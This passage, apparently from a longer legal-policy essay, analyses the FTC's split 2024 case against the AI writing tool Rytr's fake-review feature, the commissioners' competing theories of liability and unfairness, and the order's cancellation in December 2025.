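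Ferguson wrote that if the allegation were true, he "might agree" with the decision to file the complaint, but he found the allegation entirely implausible. He reasoned that writing a good review takes time, and that a consumer could enter some keywords into Rytr and correct the resulting draft.

He seems to be right about this. The FTC's examples all involved very short prompts, but someone who had washed a dog could have typed in what happened. Honest use may well have been uncommon, since a draft based on two words would need so much correction that it might save no time. But to show that honest use was negligible, the FTC needed evidence of how people ordinarily used the feature, and it offered figures only for the heaviest users.

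Ferguson also thought the case was against the public interest. He repeated his warning about regulating AI too early, and he worried about free speech because Rytr's product helped people write.

### Sitejabber, where all five agreed

Six weeks after its split vote on Rytr, the Commission voted 5–0 to use the same theory against Sitejabber, a review platform. The FTC alleged that Sitejabber asked online shoppers for ratings right after they paid, before their orders arrived, and then gave its clients tools to publish those ratings on their own websites as if they were product reviews. The FTC charged Sitejabber with deceiving consumers itself and with giving its clients the means to do so.

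Under the test in the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), supplying a product that someone could use unlawfully breaks Section 5 if, and only if, the product has "no or de minimis legal use", the supplier's purpose is to help someone deceive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will deceive. Ferguson found that Sitejabber met all three conditions and Rytr met none.

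The first part of Ferguson's test is nearly identical to what the majority had alleged about Rytr. Because Sitejabber's display tool had no honest use, he also inferred that the company knew what its clients were doing. The same inference would have applied to Rytr if its review feature had also had no honest use. The two sides were therefore closer on the law than one might expect from a 3–2 vote, and much of their disagreement was about whether people could use the feature honestly.

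Holyoak's view may have been somewhat stricter. In the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she wrote that means and instrumentalities liability is appropriate where the defendant "itself engages in deception", which seems to exclude a company that merely knows what its customers are doing. She called Rytr's tool neutral, whereas Sitejabber's clients apparently could not change what the display tool showed.

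### Slaughter and Holyoak at CES

On January 9, 2025, Slaughter and Holyoak discussed AI enforcement with former commissioners Christine Wilson and Julie Brill at CES, a technology trade show. The organizers published a 71-minute recording as *What's AI Got to Do with It* (2025). *CES 2025* (2025), a summary of the session by the law firm Wiley Rein on Wiley Connect, paraphrases Slaughter and Holyoak.

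Both commissioners wanted the FTC to keep bringing cases about AI fraud and deception. Holyoak said such cases helped law-abiding AI companies by building consumers' trust, an argument similar to Slaughter's about honest competitors. Slaughter wanted the FTC to refer more cases of outright fraud for criminal prosecution. She said fraudsters had impersonated her to get money from consumers, and called the impersonation rule an important tool against such scams.

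Slaughter and Holyoak generally agreed that a developer should not be liable when other people misuse a general-purpose AI tool without the developer's knowledge or further involvement. Slaughter's position therefore would not make the makers of pencils or word processors liable for such misuse. The two commissioners disagreed about how much knowledge or involvement was enough for liability. According to Wiley Connect, the majority, including Slaughter, believed Rytr could be liable on the facts of its case. Holyoak replied that the tool was neutral and that punishing its developer would discourage innovation. She pointed to Sitejabber as a case she did support.

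*Has the FTC Been Overreaching* (2025), an account of the same panel by the trade association ACT | The App Association, presents the majority's side as much more sweeping. According to the association, supporters of the Rytr case think the FTC must keep AI tools off the market if people could foreseeably use them to deceive. The association did not attribute this view to Slaughter by name, and the view conflicts with what she accepted about general-purpose tools.

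If Slaughter thought that developers of general-purpose tools were normally not liable, she must have seen Rytr's review feature as different. The most likely reason is that Rytr had built the feature specifically for reviews and let it make up the reviewer's experiences, and Rytr's own records showed that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. The order she voted for fits this explanation, because it banned only services dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews and let Rytr keep selling the rest of its writing assistant.

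## The unfairness charge against Rytr and the cancelled order

The Commission also charged that offering the review feature was an unfair practice. This charge rested on the three-part unfairness test that the FTC had applied to Rite Aid, not on a theory about supplying others with the means to deceive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), which Ferguson joined, deals mostly with unfairness.

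### Injury and whether shoppers could avoid it

The FTC alleged that the feature was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", causing shoppers to waste money on products that did not live up to their reviews and honest businesses to lose sales. Slaughter had endorsed a similar view in 2019, when she joined a statement by Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, in a case involving the skincare company Sunday Riley. "Fake reviews distort our markets by rewarding bad actors and harming honest companies," Chopra wrote. Truth in Advertising (2024) quoted this line in its comment supporting the Rytr order.

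Holyoak accepted that fake reviews can take sales from honest businesses. But like Ferguson, she objected that the Commission had not identified a single posted review, and she thought unfairness required proof of harm rather than speculation. She also noted that the Commission mostly did not say how long subscribers took to generate their reviews. Some of the 630 who had generated more than 100 might have done so over several years.

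Consumer Reports answered that a practice can be unfair even if it is only likely to cause injury. This is correct, and it helps the majority's case most for the heaviest users. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of their drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". Those subscribers presumably used at least some of the drafts, so the alleged facts favor the majority on likely injury. They give no basis for estimating how much money shoppers lost.

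The majority's strongest argument was that shoppers could not avoid the harm. The FTC alleged that Rytr's reviews looked so authentic that it would be difficult or impossible to tell them from real ones. Holyoak did not contest this, and neither did the Commission when it later cancelled the order. Shoppers know that some reviews are fake, but if they ignored all reviews, they would lose the honest ones too and would still have to choose a moving company.

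### The benefits of a drafting tool

The FTC alleged that a service that generated unlimited false reviews had "no legitimate benefits to the public." The allegation is circular because it assumes the reviews were false.

Holyoak thought the feature saved time and might lead people to post honest reviews they would otherwise never have written, which would help other shoppers and the businesses that deserved the praise. She thought even a wrong draft could be useful. In her example, a dog owner reads Rytr's invented claim that a shampoo reduced shedding, remembers that the dog actually shed more, and corrects the review.

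Consumer Reports considered this kind of use very unlikely because the drafts would need too much correction. It also noted that editing was not among the four steps Rytr advertised for producing a review. But it overstated its case by writing that customers could not add their own details, since the feature accepted keywords and phrases.

Truth in Advertising argued that consumers had no economic reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr marketed itself to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. The marketing is good evidence of who Rytr expected to pay. But Rytr also had a free version that included the review feature, so a dog owner who wanted to review a shampoo did not have to buy anything.

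Under the unfairness test, the majority could have admitted that some people used the feature honestly and argued that the harm from tens of thousands of fake reviews outweighed the benefit to them. Instead, it alleged that the feature had no benefits at all, which avoided the comparison the test requires. Holyoak was right to object, and the facts in the complaint do not settle whether the harm was larger than the benefits.

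A charge about missing safeguards, like the one against Rite Aid, would have been easier to defend. Consumer Reports pointed to the FTC's successful case against QChex, which let customers create checks on any bank account number without reasonable safeguards to ensure they controlled the account. Under such a charge, the benefits of Rytr's feature would have mattered much less, because a sensible limit on bulk reviews would hardly have affected an honest reviewer.

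Holyoak also objected to the settlement itself. She thought the Commission should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would be very unlikely to accept, because other companies read them and may change what they do for fear of facing similar charges. The worry is reasonable, since AI developers could not tell from an untested complaint what the law allowed, but it does not show that a court would have rejected the charge.

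### The public comments and the Commission's replies

Four of the eight commenters who received replies supported the case, and some of them wanted the Commission to go further. The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Consumers League asked for rules requiring companies to restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant to break the law, according to the federation's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024). For Rytr, that would have meant blocking obvious attempts to generate reviews in bulk. The Commission declined, replying that its ban was "appropriately broad relative to the allegations". Yet the coalition's proposal was aimed at the heavy users, whose activity was the Commission's best evidence.

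SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, supported the four unanimous cases in Operation AI Comply but asked the Commission to withdraw the Rytr order. It repeated the dissenters' objection that the harm was speculative and warned of a chilling effect on the whole AI industry. It also asked what separated the review feature from the rest of Rytr's service, since a subscriber could just as easily write a fake review with the "Email" feature.

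Consumer Reports had considered a harder case, in which ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington when asked. It thought OpenAI should take some measures against this, but argued that the balance of costs and benefits was different for a general-purpose system, because anticipating every misuse is expensive and restrictions might block good uses. Little would be lost by restricting a tool that only wrote reviews. This argument is a good answer to SIIA, and it fits what Slaughter later said about general-purpose tools at CES. But the ChatGPT example suggests that banning Rytr's feature would do little to reduce the supply of fake reviews.

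The Commission's reply letters, collected in FTC (2024), are the closest thing to an official answer to the dissents. It sent essentially the same text to SIIA, the industry group TechNet, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an anonymous critic. The Commission repeated its figures on heavy users and wrote that the complaint and order were "narrowly focused on the facts of the case" and did not mean that "any company simply offering review generation services" was breaking the law. Slaughter voted for these letters and the final order on December 16, 2024, when the Commission again split 3–2. She therefore endorsed this narrow reading of the case, although the words are the Commission's.

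In its letters, the Commission did not answer the main objections. It wrote that Rytr's reviews would have been fake "if posted online", but did not say that anyone had posted them, and it did not discuss the benefits Holyoak had listed. The narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with the order, which banned Rytr from selling any dedicated review tool, even one that limited each customer to a single review.

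### The set-aside order

Ferguson was due to become chair the month after the majority approved the final order, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, which had lasted about a year.

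Slaughter was no longer in office to vote. If she and Bedoya had still been there and voted to keep the order, the commission would have split 2–2 and the order would have survived.

The FTC can cancel an order if it decides the public interest requires it. In the order setting aside the Rytr settlement (FTC), Ferguson and Meador reasoned that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, so the settlement protected nobody and any burden it placed on AI was undue. They concluded that the unfairness charge did not adequately allege any likely injury, which went further than Holyoak, who had called herself skeptical. They also found no evidence for the claim that the feature had almost no legitimate use.

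They were right about the missing evidence, but they misread the complaint in one of their arguments. They wrote that the 2024 Commission had acknowledged a legitimate use, "creating an editable first draft of a review". In the paragraph they cited, the Commission had alleged only that Rytr produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, to describe how easily subscribers could make fakes.

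Ferguson and Meador gave little detail about the order's burden. The direct burden on Rytr was probably small, since it had already withdrawn the feature and could keep selling its other tools. The stronger argument was that the order might discourage other developers, as Holyoak had feared.

Before cancelling an order, the FTC normally has to tell the company what it proposes and give it 30 days to answer. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived this procedure. Two sets of commissioners had reached opposite conclusions about the same complaint, and no court had decided which was right.

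### Slaughter's argument for consensus

While her case against Trump was before the Supreme Court, Slaughter wrote an article for *The Regulatory Review* about what she thinks makes FTC decisions last (*What Humphrey's Legacy Protects*, 2026). After losing, she returned to the subject on August 3, 2026, in her first public speech as a former commissioner (Slaughter, *Keynote Remarks*, 2026). She argued that protecting commissioners from being fired at will had encouraged the two parties to seek agreement and left the minority free to dissent.

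In the article, she wrote that when control of the Commission changes, "party-line policies are likely to be overturned". A majority that wants its decision to last therefore has a reason to win votes from the other party. One of her examples was a new form for companies reporting planned mergers. The three Democrats could have passed the version they preferred, but they made concessions to get Republican support, and the Republicans later kept the rule and defended it in court. Litigation had left the form "in limbo" by August, but Slaughter was confident that a party-line version would have been gone the day after Trump's inauguration.

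Slaughter did not mention Rytr or DoNotPay in the article or the speech, so applying her argument to them is an inference, but both cases fit it well. The Commission approved the Rytr order 3–2 and cancelled it a year later. It approved the final DoNotPay order 5–0 on January 16, 2025, and Ferguson and Meador cited that order in the decision to cancel Rytr's as an example of enforcement that the FTC would continue.

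The FTC's rule against fake reviews is an even closer comparison, because it concerns the same problem and the same five commissioners adopted it unanimously. On the day the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of that rule (DLA Piper, *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order*, 2025). The head of its consumer protection bureau said the letters showed "readiness to enforce the rule" (Gennaro, *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*, 2025).

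But the Rytr order may have been cancelled simply because its legal theory was weaker. DoNotPay had made unsupported claims about its own product, and Republicans would probably have kept that order whatever the original vote. Ferguson thought the Rytr theory was wrong in 2024, and a year later he had the power to act on that view. If the weak theory was the reason, it led to both the 3–2 vote and the cancellation, rather than the vote causing the cancellation. These examples are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the case with the most doubtful theory was also the one that split the Commission. A party-line order based on a conventional theory would be a better test.

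The explanations also overlap. To win Ferguson's vote, the majority would probably have had to allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, what its heaviest users were doing. That allegation would also have made the case stronger in court and more likely to last.

It is less clear that job protection produces this kind of bargaining. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report* (2026), Maureen Ohlhausen, a former Republican acting chair, said at the August conference that the benefits Slaughter described came more from the FTC's norms than from job protection, and she thought some of those norms had begun to break down under President Biden. The Rytr case gives her some support, because all five commissioners still had legal protection from removal at will in 2024 and the majority went ahead without a Republican vote.

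Slaughter's point about dissents is better supported. She quoted Ferguson, who had said that the more than 400 pages of dissents he wrote while in the minority added value. In Rytr, he and Holyoak told the public that the FTC had not identified any posted reviews, which the majority's press releases did not mention. SIIA used their statements in its comment, and the Commission relied on them when it cancelled the order.

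Slaughter also said that having to defend one's decisions in public was "very important for political accountability". By that standard, she or another member of the majority should have published an answer to the Rytr dissents in 2024. In December 2025, no dissenting commissioner was there to point out that Ferguson and Meador had misread the complaint.
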